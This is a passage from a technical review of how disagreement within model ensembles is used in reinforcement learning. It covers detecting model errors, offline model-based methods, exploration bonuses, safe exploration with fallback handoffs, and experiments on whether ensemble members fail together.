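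A gate only needs to pick out the bad steps. Lu and colleagues found that errors along a rollout often come in spikes, after which the predictions can recover, and they tested how well each score detects the spikes. MOReL's score is higher for a random step from the worst 10% by error than for a random step from the rest about 90% of the time, and 93% of the time when the bad step comes from the worst 1%. But because the worst steps are so rare, many alarms are still false. Average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct across different thresholds, was only 0.26 for the worst 1%, compared with 0.01 for guessing.

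They repeated the test with a different target, the steps farthest from any recorded step. Disagreement was worse at finding these, with 77% instead of 90% for the top tenth. The ensemble's members can agree far from the data, and sometimes they are right to, because a body in the air falls the same way at a speed nobody recorded. But neural networks can also treat very different inputs as nearly the same, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A dynamics ensemble used for handoff is therefore better at warning of wrong predictions than of new situations. An operator who wants to be called whenever the robot meets something new would also need another detector.

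The spikes also affect the choice between halting a rollout and applying a penalty, because halting discards any good predictions that follow a spike. The tuned settings often combined a penalty with rollouts of 12 to 47 steps, far longer than the one or five steps in MOPO.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If penalties work because they steer the policy away from model errors, a perfect model should need no penalty at all. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and keeping everything else the same. With no model error, every dynamics penalty is zero, so one experiment covers all such methods. These are the scores on data from half-trained policies, with MOBILE, a leading penalty method, in the first column:

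| Robot | Learned model, with penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero | True dynamics, with their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Perfect dynamics cut the score by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets. HalfCheetah's scores fell little, so the paper's phrase "completely fail" is too strong for that robot.

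The cause is the length of the rollouts. To keep errors from building up, most of these methods start each rollout from a recorded state and stop after a few steps. Suppose it takes at least five steps to reach a certain stumble from any recorded state, and rollouts last five steps. The stumble can then appear only as the last state of a rollout. The usual update for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

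The update uses the value at $s'$ but changes only the value at $s$. No step starts from the stumble, so nothing corrects its value. If the true value is 50 and the network happens to output 500, updates pass most of the error to the step before it, and the policy learns to head for the stumble. Because a single network computes all the values, raising some of them can raise the stumble's value again. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states.

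Two good pieces of evidence support this explanation. The first is that on Walker2d the Q-values exceeded ten billion, while the reward per step was about 4 in both the learned model and the real simulator, so the rewards in the learned model couldn't have caused the explosion. The second comes from a small two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Training failed there in the same way, but it succeeded when the correct values were inserted at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states sampled.

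Dynamics penalties probably helped on these benchmarks partly by accident. Models tend to be less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing uncertainty keeps the policy away from those states. But MOPO's penalty correlated only loosely (0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets) with the disagreement of a Q-ensemble, which identifies these states more directly.

The proposed remedy, called RAVL, drops the dynamics penalty and trains an ensemble of Q-functions, usually ten. The update uses the lowest of their values:

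$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s',\pi(s')).$$

The Q-functions agree on states where they have been trained, so taking the minimum changes little there. At an edge-of-reach state they differ, so the minimum is low and training does not steer the policy toward it. RAVL did well with perfect dynamics and roughly matched the best penalty methods with learned dynamics.

A good benchmark score for a method with a dynamics penalty is therefore poor evidence that the penalty detects model errors. The replay test by Lu and colleagues is much better evidence because it compares the penalties directly with the errors. MOReL is a partial exception. Its rollouts ran for 400 or 500 steps, which should have left far fewer states reachable only at the end of a rollout, so the edge-of-reach problem is less likely to explain its results. Sims and colleagues also note that the learned models on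 these benchmarks are very accurate over short rollouts. Where models are less accurate, both model errors and the edge-of-reach problem may matter.

### Halting late and without a penalty

An algorithm that halts a rollout must still assign a value to the steps that would have followed. MOReL assigns a large penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead moves the rollout to a state where every later reward is zero. This discourages halting when ordinary steps give positive rewards, but if every step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal, the policy would have an incentive to halt early.

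Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use neither. Their method, NEUBAY, cuts the rollout and lets the Q-function estimate the rest. It trains 100 dynamics models and measures disagreement as the standard deviation of their predictions. Each rollout follows a single model from start to finish, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to work out from experience which of the models fits the world it is in. The threshold is a percentile of the disagreement on the recorded steps. They compared four thresholds on 12 D4RL datasets:

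| Threshold | Recorded steps above it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | none | 80.1 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | 69.6 |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 100 | 45.1 |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 | 22.5 |

The strictest gate did worst by far. If imagined steps resemble recorded ones, a threshold at the 90th percentile ends a rollout after about ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-function's estimate of the remaining return is then weighted by $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, and without a penalty nothing prevents that estimate from being far too high. After 500 steps, the weight is less than 1%. At the loosest threshold, a quarter of the rollouts typically ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

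This threshold is also the loosest that Kidambi and colleagues allowed in their search. It depends on the single most uncertain step in the data, which makes it sensitive to outliers. With five models instead of 100, the average score fell to 65.9. Adding a small penalty for disagreement did not change the average, and a large one lowered it to 57.4. But the effect varied widely between datasets, and on one Hopper dataset a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8.

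On average, NEUBAY scored close to the best method with explicit pessimism, which reached 83.6, but on a set of maze tasks it scored 28.8 against 64.9. The threshold that works best here shouldn't be copied to a handoff gate, because halting an imagined rollout too early leaves the policy dependent on unreliable value estimates, while stopping a real robot too early mostly wastes someone's time.

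### Cutting rollouts while the model itself is learning

Disagreement can also limit the length of the rollouts used to train the dynamics model. The model learns to predict many steps ahead by taking its own outputs as inputs, but early in training those outputs are poor, so long rollouts waste computation. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) stop each batch of rollouts once the average disagreement among five heads of one network passes a threshold. Every rollout runs for 4 to 32 steps. The data came from simulations of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, and the simpler Ant.

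| Training on ANYmal-D | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Stopped by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The last two rows give the step counts needed to match the first row's accuracy. Stopping by disagreement saved 72% of the rollout steps, but always using eight steps saved 66%. Stopping by disagreement had a clearer advantage in predictions 160 steps ahead. On Ant, it also learned faster than training with a fixed 32 steps.

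Dropout was a poor substitute for the five heads. At dropout rates of 10% and 40%, rollouts stayed at the four-step minimum. At 80%, they grew longer, but the predictions were less accurate than with the heads.

Zymla and colleagues then ran a control. They recorded the rollout lengths throughout training and trained new models with the same lengths but no disagreement check. The new models were equally accurate. The gain therefore comes from starting with short rollouts and moving to longer ones, and disagreement is only a convenient way to set the schedule. The experiment doesn't show that disagreement identifies the right moment to stop in a given situation. Policies trained with the resulting model were not clearly better either.

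### Cutting a planner's lookahead

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) uses MOReL's score while the agent is acting, which brings it closer to a handoff. The method adds a planner to a trained agent, meant to help it cope with changes such as a heavier body or more friction. Before each action, the planner imagines rollouts in which it shifts every predicted state slightly in the direction that looks worst for the agent, then adjusts the action to do well despite these shifts. Because the shifts can carry a rollout away from what the model has learned, the planner cuts the rollout when MOReL's score, the largest distance between the ensemble members' predictions, exceeds a threshold.

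On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, the planner made the agent more robust when ensemble disagreement stopped the imagined rollouts. Without this cutoff, the agent did worse than with no planner. This is direct evidence that disagreement can keep a system from acting on bad predictions, although it comes from five training runs on one simple task.

Herremans and colleagues found the thresholds by hand, settling on 0.05 for Reacher and 5.0 for Hopper. They increased the shifts until normal performance collapsed, then lowered the threshold to restore it. Depending on the graphics card, planning each action took 14 to 24 milliseconds for Reacher with five steps of lookahead, and 90 to 150 milliseconds for Hopper with 20 steps.

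When the ensemble members disagree, this planner simulates fewer steps ahead and the agent keeps acting. To hand off control, it would need another rule, such as calling a person when the members disagree about the first step or two.

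## Experiments that reward disagreement instead of avoiding it

Herremans and colleagues' planner plans fewer steps ahead where its models disagree. Other agents receive a reward for visiting states where their models disagree. Disagreement marks situations an agent can still learn from, so researchers use it to direct exploration, mostly in simulators, where mistakes do little harm.

### One number with two signs

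An ensemble's disagreement can enter a decision through a simple score:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} + k \times \text{disagreement}.$$

A positive $k$ makes the agent explore, and a negative $k$ makes it cautious, as with MOPO's penalty on uncertain steps. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between a familiar route and a new one, and its ensemble estimates the value of each:

| Route | Mean | Standard deviation | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=-1$ |
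|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| New | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The robot takes the new route if $k$ is above 0.4 and the familiar one if it is below. A gate that hands off control when the standard deviation exceeds 2 would do so on the new route but not on the familiar one.

If the new route is really worth 8, a robot with $k$ at zero or below never collects the data that would correct its estimate of 4. If the route is really worth 1, a few trips reveal that, but each trip loses 4 points. That loss is acceptable in a simulator, but not if the low value represents a fall down a staircase.

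### Disagreement and pure noise

An older exploration method, often called curiosity, rewards the agent when its model predicts the next state badly. But no model can predict pure noise, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for observing it.

Suppose a robot can flip a coin, and its models must predict 0 for tails or 1 for heads. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average, about 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however often the robot flips the coin. If each member of an ensemble instead learns from its own bootstrap sample of the $n$ flips so far, the variance between members is about $0.25/n$, which is 0.025 after 10 flips and 0.00025 after 1,000. A robot rewarded for disagreement is therefore drawn to the coin at first, but the attraction fades. It fades only because the variance compares the members' predicted averages. If each member guessed heads or tails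 at random, they would keep disagreeing.

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) used the variance of five dynamics models' predictions as the reward. In a toy task with handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by another 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward based on prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but the reward based on disagreement fell to almost zero for both.

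Another experiment used an existing simulated maze with a television that showed a random picture whenever the agent changed the channel. The two kinds of reward worked about equally well without the television, but the agent rewarded for disagreement learned to reach the goal better when the television was there. It also did better in Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action half the time. Dropout was again a poor substitute for separate models.

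### A robot arm that looks for surprises

Pathak and colleagues then used disagreement to train a physical robot arm, with three objects on a table and no task reward. Each action specified where to reach, at what angle, and whether to grasp or push, which gave about 1.6 million possible actions. After 700 interactions, they tested the arm on new objects. About 67% of its actions touched an object, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error.

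The last comparison isn't a clean test of disagreement, because the two policies also learned in different ways. Prediction error depends on what the world does next, so the curious policy had to learn by trial and error. Disagreement depends only on the models, so Pathak and colleagues could calculate how to change an action to increase it. In a simulated version of the task, this calculation made learning about ten times faster than trial and error with the same reward, so the difference in learning method probably explains much of the gap.

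### Planning toward disagreement

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, point out that most exploring agents learn how new a situation was only after reaching it, when it is no longer new. Their agent, Plan2Explore, instead plans to reach situations it expects to be new. It learns a world model from camera images, along with five small networks that each predict features of the next image. It then trains an exploration policy on rollouts imagined by the world model, using the variance of the five predictions as the reward, and collects more data with that policy.

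The agent receives a task only after this phase, and then trains a second policy inside the world model without further experience. Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated control tasks and compared it with Dreamer, an agent that had the task's reward from the start. A perfect score is about 1,000.

| How the agent collected data | Average of 20 tasks | Swinging up a pendulum | Walking on four legs |
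|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking disagreement | 564 | 793 | 183 |
| Seeking prediction error | 489 | 57 | 368 |
| Random actions | 342 | 17 | 130 |
| Dreamer, with task rewards | 695 | 829 | 921 |

Disagreement had the best average of the three methods without task rewards, but half its lead over prediction error comes from the pendulum task. Prediction error beat disagreement on eight of the 20 tasks, and random actions did on four. Each result comes from only three training runs. The paper's claim that Plan2Explore almost matches Dreamer holds for some tasks but not for walking on four legs.

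Planning more than doubled the average score in a second test, on eight tasks, where the agents explored for a million steps and then practiced the task for 150,000. Plan2Explore averaged 644, while a version that looked only one step beyond its recorded data averaged 259.

Broad exploration also produced a more general model. The data Dreamer collected while learning to run forward was little use for running backward or doing flips, whereas Plan2Explore's model supported all of these. A handoff gate built on such a model could raise fewer false alarms, since fewer harmless situations would be unfamiliar.

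### A bonus for acting and a discount for learning

*SUNRISE* (Lee, Laskin and colleagues, 2020) both rewards and penalizes disagreement within one agent. It trains five policies, each with its own Q-function. At every step, each policy proposes an action, and the agent takes the one with the highest mean Q-value plus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation across the Q-functions. Because $\lambda$ is positive, disagreement raises an action's score, which encourages exploration.

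Uncertain Q-values count for less when the agent learns. SUNRISE multiplies the loss for each update of a Q-function by

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{T s}} + 0.5,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the Q-values at the next state and $T$ is a setting. If the members agree exactly, the weight is 1. With $T = 10$ and a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about 0.62, and it never falls below 0.5. The agent therefore seeks out uncertain actions but is slower to believe uncertain estimates of what follows. This is a milder kind of caution than a penalty, because it doesn't lower the value of an uncertain action.

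On all five simulated robots tested, SUNRISE scored higher after 200,000 training steps than the single-agent method it builds on. The gain was large on Hopper (from 1,781 to 2,643) but small on HalfCheetah (from 4,474 to 4,502). These scores don't separate the effects of the bonus and the weighting, but other tests suggest that both helped. The bonus made learning much faster on a task where a cart had to swing up a pole and rewards were rare, and the weighting helped when the experimenters added noise to the rewards. Random weights between 0.5 and 1 did worse than weights based on disagreement, so the benefit didn't come simply from smaller updates.

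### Why exploring undermines a gate

An agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement seeks out the situations in which a cautious agent would hand off control. If the same disagreement triggers its own handoffs, they will interrupt its most informative steps. Raising the handoff threshold lets the agent explore these situations, but without the protection that handoffs provide.

The other problem appears after the agent has visited a state and trained on it, because the disagreement there falls, as Sekar and colleagues note. Suppose a robot explores the top of a staircase. After fifty passes without a fall, its dynamics models agree closely on how it moves there, so the gate no longer triggers, although the edge is as close as before. If the robot does fall, the models may come to agree about the fall too, and a gate that checks only for agreement still won't trigger.

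Exploring first and acting later, as Plan2Explore does, lets a system reward disagreement in the first phase and penalize it in the second. Lütjens and colleagues make the change gradual by increasing the penalty on uncertainty during training. Neither schedule protects a physical robot while it explores.

### Curiosity with a learned blocker

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, kept the reward for disagreement but removed most of it near danger. A person first labeled states as safe or catastrophic, and an ensemble of four networks, the Blocker, learned to imitate these judgments. If $\sigma^2$ is the disagreement of the dynamics models and $p$ the Blocker's average probability of catastrophe, the exploration reward is proportional to

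$$\sigma^2 (1-p)^\alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 2$, a state with $p = 0.1$ keeps 81% of its reward for disagreement, and one with $p = 0.9$ keeps only 1%.

The Blocker also controls a handoff. Before each action, the system predicts where the current policy would lead over the next one to ten steps, depending on the task. If the predicted probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold at any of these steps, a planner takes over and searches for a safer action without human involvement.

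Xu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, such as steering a puck around a forbidden area. The method had almost no catastrophes in the two puck tasks and far fewer than unprotected learners in the others. An earlier method that checked only the immediate action worked when the puck could stop at once but failed when the puck needed a dozen steps to brake.

The contribution of the reward for disagreement is harder to determine. In the task where the puck could stop at once, both methods looked equally far ahead, but the new one learned faster. Xu and colleagues attribute this to exploration, but their method also received a graded penalty near danger, which the earlier one lacked. They also didn't report results for a version that kept the exploration reward at full strength near danger.

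Disagreement within the Blocker never triggers the handoff, because the rule uses the average of its four networks' outputs. The threshold was 96% in three of the tasks, so if three networks gave a catastrophe a probability of 100% and the fourth gave it 80%, the average would be 95% and the policy would keep control.

Labeling took about three to five hours of human time per task, at a tenth of a second per label. To collect enough examples of danger, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent next to an obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it. On a physical robot, they would need records of past accidents or a person who could recognize danger before contact.

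### Exploring within a safety limit

More recent methods define safety as a limit on a quantity totaled over an episode, such as the number of collisions. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) begins with a set of policies already known to be safe. In the first stage, the agent chooses the policies from this set that lead to the most uncertain states. The new data narrows the range of plausible dynamics models, which can show that more policies are safe and so expand the set. In the second stage, the agent maximizes the task's reward. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also plans toward informative states, but only along paths that are safe under every plausible model.

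*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines the two stages and adds a handoff in a method called SOOPER. The standard deviation between the dynamics models increases both the predicted reward, which encourages exploration, and the predicted cost, which encourages caution. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then handing control to a conservative fallback policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback acts instead.

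Suppose the cost limit is 10, the robot has already used 4, and the models predict that the next action will add 3. If disagreement adds 2, the total is 9 and the robot goes ahead. If disagreement adds 4, the total is 11 and the fallback takes over. More data might reduce that 4 to 1, which would allow the same action. But if the predicted cost is 7, the total is at least 11 even when the models agree perfectly. As long as the cost prediction is right, agreement alone can't make a dangerous action acceptable, which solves the staircase problem.

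SOOPER stayed within its limit throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the fallback was trained on. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires, with control actions updated 60 times a second. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the limit and finished with about twice the fallback's reward. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement. The limit applies to average cost, so some collisions could still occur.

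*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether caution about disagreement improves safety. Its method requires a policy to meet the cost limit in every sampled dynamics model, not just on average. If five models predict costs of 2, 3, 2, 4 and 9 and the limit is 5, the policy would pass on the mean of 4 but fails because the fifth prediction exceeds the limit. In two simulated tasks, the full method never broke the limit during training, but a version that checked only the mean did. On a similar race car, with an ensemble of cost estimates, checking only the mean led to higher collision costs, although each version had only three runs. Eysenbach and colleagues, however, found little difference between using the mean and using the most pessimistic member in their continuous tasks.

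Vignola and colleagues also avoid having to choose $k$. Their agent maximizes reward while keeping the total uncertainty along its planned path above a minimum. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets that minimum, the requirement changes nothing. If no safe policy can meet it, exploration ends. On the pendulum, this method learned faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

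The safety guarantee holds only if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. If each model has a probability $q$ of being close, the chance that none of the $M$ models is close is $(1-q)^M$. If $q$ is one in a thousand, it takes about 4,600 models to bring this chance below 1%. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof covers models drawn at random from a known prior, not a handful of trained networks. If all the networks underestimate the danger of the same path, requiring all of them to rate it safe adds no protection.

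## Tests of whether ensemble members fail together

A gate that relies on disagreement misses any error that all the members share. We can't work out from theory how common such errors are, so researchers have measured them, first in programs written by people and later in neural networks.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and compares their outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a preset delay and the crew relied on backup procedures. Some Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both systems switch to a fallback when the programs disagree, which works only if the versions don't make the same mistake at the same time.

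Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California separately wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

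The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one California program also failed in all of those cases.

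Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may remove the more individual mistakes first.

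How much shared failures weaken a gate depends on how many versions it compares. Since at most eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure. But a system that ran only the Virginia and California programs above would have had no correct version in those 323 cases, and would have detected the failures only if the two wrong outputs differed.

The program by the most experienced real-time programmer among the students also shared several faults with others, so inexperience may not fully explain the shared faults. The experiment covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to others. A bigger experiment might not show whether versions fail independently in the most critical systems, because Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*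 that testing can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Language models have since made extra versions easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again. If one language model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

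### What different starting weights achieve

The networks in a deep ensemble have the same architecture and training data, so one would expect them to share even more errors than 27 programmers. The random starting weights are meant to prevent this. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and then tested them on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. The predictions of networks with different starting weights diverged by 0.384 on average, compared with 0.153 for snapshots from a single training run. Changing the starting weights also added more diversity than changing the order of the training data, and changing both added the most.

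The networks' errors were still not fully independent. Suppose two networks each label 90% of the photos correctly and their errors are independent. The probability that exactly one is right is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, and the probability that both are wrong in different ways is about 0.01, so they should give different labels to about 19% of the photos. Fort and colleagues calculated this rate for independent networks as accurate as theirs, and the real networks disagreed less often, so they must have shared more of their errors.

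### Disagreement compared with one larger network

A classifier outputs probabilities, so even a single network expresses some uncertainty. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement adds anything to it. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $U = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. For an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities,

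$$U(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average } U \text{ of the members} + \text{disagreement}.$$

If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives the reverse, each has an uncertainty of 0.18. Their averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class, with an uncertainty of 0.5, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.32. If both networks had given 0.5 and 0.5, the total uncertainty would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

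If disagreement helps detect unfamiliar images beyond what the members' own uncertainty shows, it should be higher on them than on familiar images about which the members are equally uncertain. In 13 ensembles, disagreement was higher on unfamiliar images overall. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference was at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. Almost all the extra disagreement came from images about which the individual members were already uncertain.

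Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that performed about as well. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The correlation between these improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones. This fits the theory of Dern and colleagues, in which disagreement measures how far a larger model's prediction would differ.

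These results apply less clearly to robots. The unfamiliar images were new or distorted pictures of the same classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about entirely new kinds of objects. Many policies also output only a steering command, without probabilities. A single larger policy of this kind might steer better but would still give no warning, whereas an ensemble gives one when its members disagree.

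### Forcing the members apart

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested a remedy for members that agree too much, which is to reward them for disagreeing during training. It used four measures of diversity and trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers in all. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but it worsened 61% of the ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, three large networks together classified 71.5% of images correctly with ordinary training, 71.1% with moderate encouragement and 70.2% with strong encouragement.

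Pushing large networks to disagree can hurt accuracy because most of their predictions are already confident and correct. If three networks each give the right class a probability of 0.98, they can differ substantially only if at least one lowers its probability. If one drops to, say, 0.60, the average falls to 0.85, and the others can't make up the difference because probabilities can't exceed 1. Spreading out only the wrong predictions would avoid this, but would require knowing in advance which ones are wrong. Small networks can benefit more from disagreement because they make more mistakes and are less confident.

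Steering commands and other continuous outputs don't have this ceiling. If the right command is 0.10, one member can output 0.05 and another 0.15, and their average is still right. Abe and colleagues found that large networks trained to predict numbers, unlike the classifiers, can benefit when ensemble members are encouraged to disagree.

All of these experiments measured the accuracy of the combined prediction, not how well disagreement warns of errors. Discouraging diversity left 74% of the large ensembles at least as accurate as before, but a gate that relied on their disagreement would have had less of it to act on. Encouraging diversity could conceivably improve a gate while making the policy slightly worse, but it will cause more false alarms if the members also disagree more on inputs they get right.

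### False diversity from joint training

Training the members together to minimize the error of their mean also rewards disagreement. To study this, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles with the loss

$$\text{average member error} - \beta \times \text{disagreement},$$

where $\beta = 0$ means separate training and $\beta = 1$ means fully joint training. Their name for the canceling shifts mentioned earlier is learner collusion. For example, two members that both predict 3 might shift to 13 and −7. Their mean is still 3, but their variance has gone from 0 to 100 although neither has learned anything new.

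On four regression datasets, disagreement rose steeply as $\beta$ approached 1, often to well above the squared error of the mean prediction. Jeffares and colleagues subtracted each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's mean prediction unchanged. This removed about half of the disagreement in the jointly trained ensembles. Dropping random members sharply increased these ensembles' error, because the remaining members' offsets no longer canceled out. With smaller values of $\beta$, dropping members did little harm.

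Engineers could run both checks before using an ensemble for handoffs, since they need only some ordinary test data.

### Q-functions that learn from shared targets

Q-functions can also become too similar because of the targets they learn from. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, studied offline reinforcement learning with a cautious score for each action, the mean of the members' Q-values minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The members themselves can learn in two ways. With independent targets, member $i$ uses its own estimate for the next state:

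$$y_i = r + \gamma\,Q_i(s',\pi(s')).$$

With shared targets, every member learns the same, already cautious number:

$$y = r + \gamma\left[\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i(s',\pi(s')) - \operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\right].$$

Many methods used shared targets, either in this form or with the minimum of the members' estimates. Such targets can make estimates less cautious, even though they look more cautious, because lowering a network's target in one state can raise its estimate in another. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 in state B and 2 in state A, and each point added to the target in B lowers the estimate in A by half a point. Subtracting 10 in B then raises the estimate in A by 5. Subtracting A's own 2 still leaves a bonus of 3, if we ignore the discount factor. With independent targets, the members' differences in B carry over to A before the method takes the standard deviation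 there. Since a standard deviation can't be negative, subtracting it never turns uncertainty into a bonus.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks. They also simulated 1,000 random toy problems with linear models, and in 221 of them shared targets produced a bonus somewhere.

Shared targets also cause problems for handoffs. In the earlier example of a corridor with an unopened door, the ensemble members would agree until the robot had almost reached the door.

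The hardest tests were mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a distant corner after learning from recordings of arbitrary walks. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely, with either 4 or 64 members. Independent targets beat the best earlier method:

| Maze and dataset | Best earlier method | Independent targets, 4 members | Independent targets, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|
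| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The settings for caution were tuned separately for each maze, and most of these results also used a second penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Neither the tuning nor the penalty can explain why shared targets failed, because that version differed from the successful one by only two lines of code. The difference between shared and independent targets was smaller on simpler walking and running tasks. Four members that shared their minimum as a target did as well as four independent ones, but with 64 members, the scores with shared targets dropped significantly on seven of 12 datasets.

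### Q-functions with different slopes

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, kept the shared minimum and tried to make the members differ in another way. Their first method, SAC-N, trains $N$ Q-functions toward

$$y = r + \gamma\left[\min_j Q_j(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right],$$

where $a'$ is an action drawn from the policy and the last term encourages varied actions. Over 18 datasets it averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL, the leading earlier method. But on the hopping robot it needed 200 to 500 Q-functions.

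It needed so many because the Q-functions had similar slopes. Suppose two of them value a recorded action at 10, and their values rise by 3 and 3.1 for each unit of change in the action. Two units away, they estimate 16 and 16.2, so taking the minimum, 16, barely penalizes this untried action. If the slopes were 3 and −1, the estimates would be 16 and 8, and the minimum would be 8. When the slopes are similar, the ensemble needs many members before one gives a low enough value.

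The second method, EDAC, therefore adds a penalty for similar slopes to the training loss:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos\left(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\, \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\right).$$

Here $\nabla_a Q_i$ is the direction in which changing the action raises member $i$'s value fastest, the cosine is 1 when two such directions coincide, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. EDAC averaged 85.2 and needed fewer than 50 Q-functions on the hopping robot. It helped most on a task with only 5,000 recorded steps, in which a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen. EDAC scored 52.1 on that task, compared with 9.5 for SAC-N. The gradients $\nabla_a Q_i$ exist only for continuous actions, but *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the penalty to discrete actions by comparing how much each member's value changes from one action to another.

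EDAC seems to succeed where forced diversity in classifiers failed because it lets ensemble members agree on the values of recorded actions and makes their estimates diverge away from the data. The classifiers had to disagree about the training examples, including those they already got right. The fixed random networks of Osband and colleagues produce the same pattern as EDAC, which a handoff gate needs. However, An and colleagues didn't test EDAC on the mazes where shared targets failed, or use its disagreement to trigger a handoff.

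### Larger networks disagree less

Averaging the predictions of 12 networks reduces their variance between training runs to a twelfth of a single network's, so averages disagree less than single networks do. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, showed this by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups and comparing the groups' average predictions. Larger groups disagreed less with each other, even about images unlike the training data, and their disagreement was slightly worse at detecting such images.

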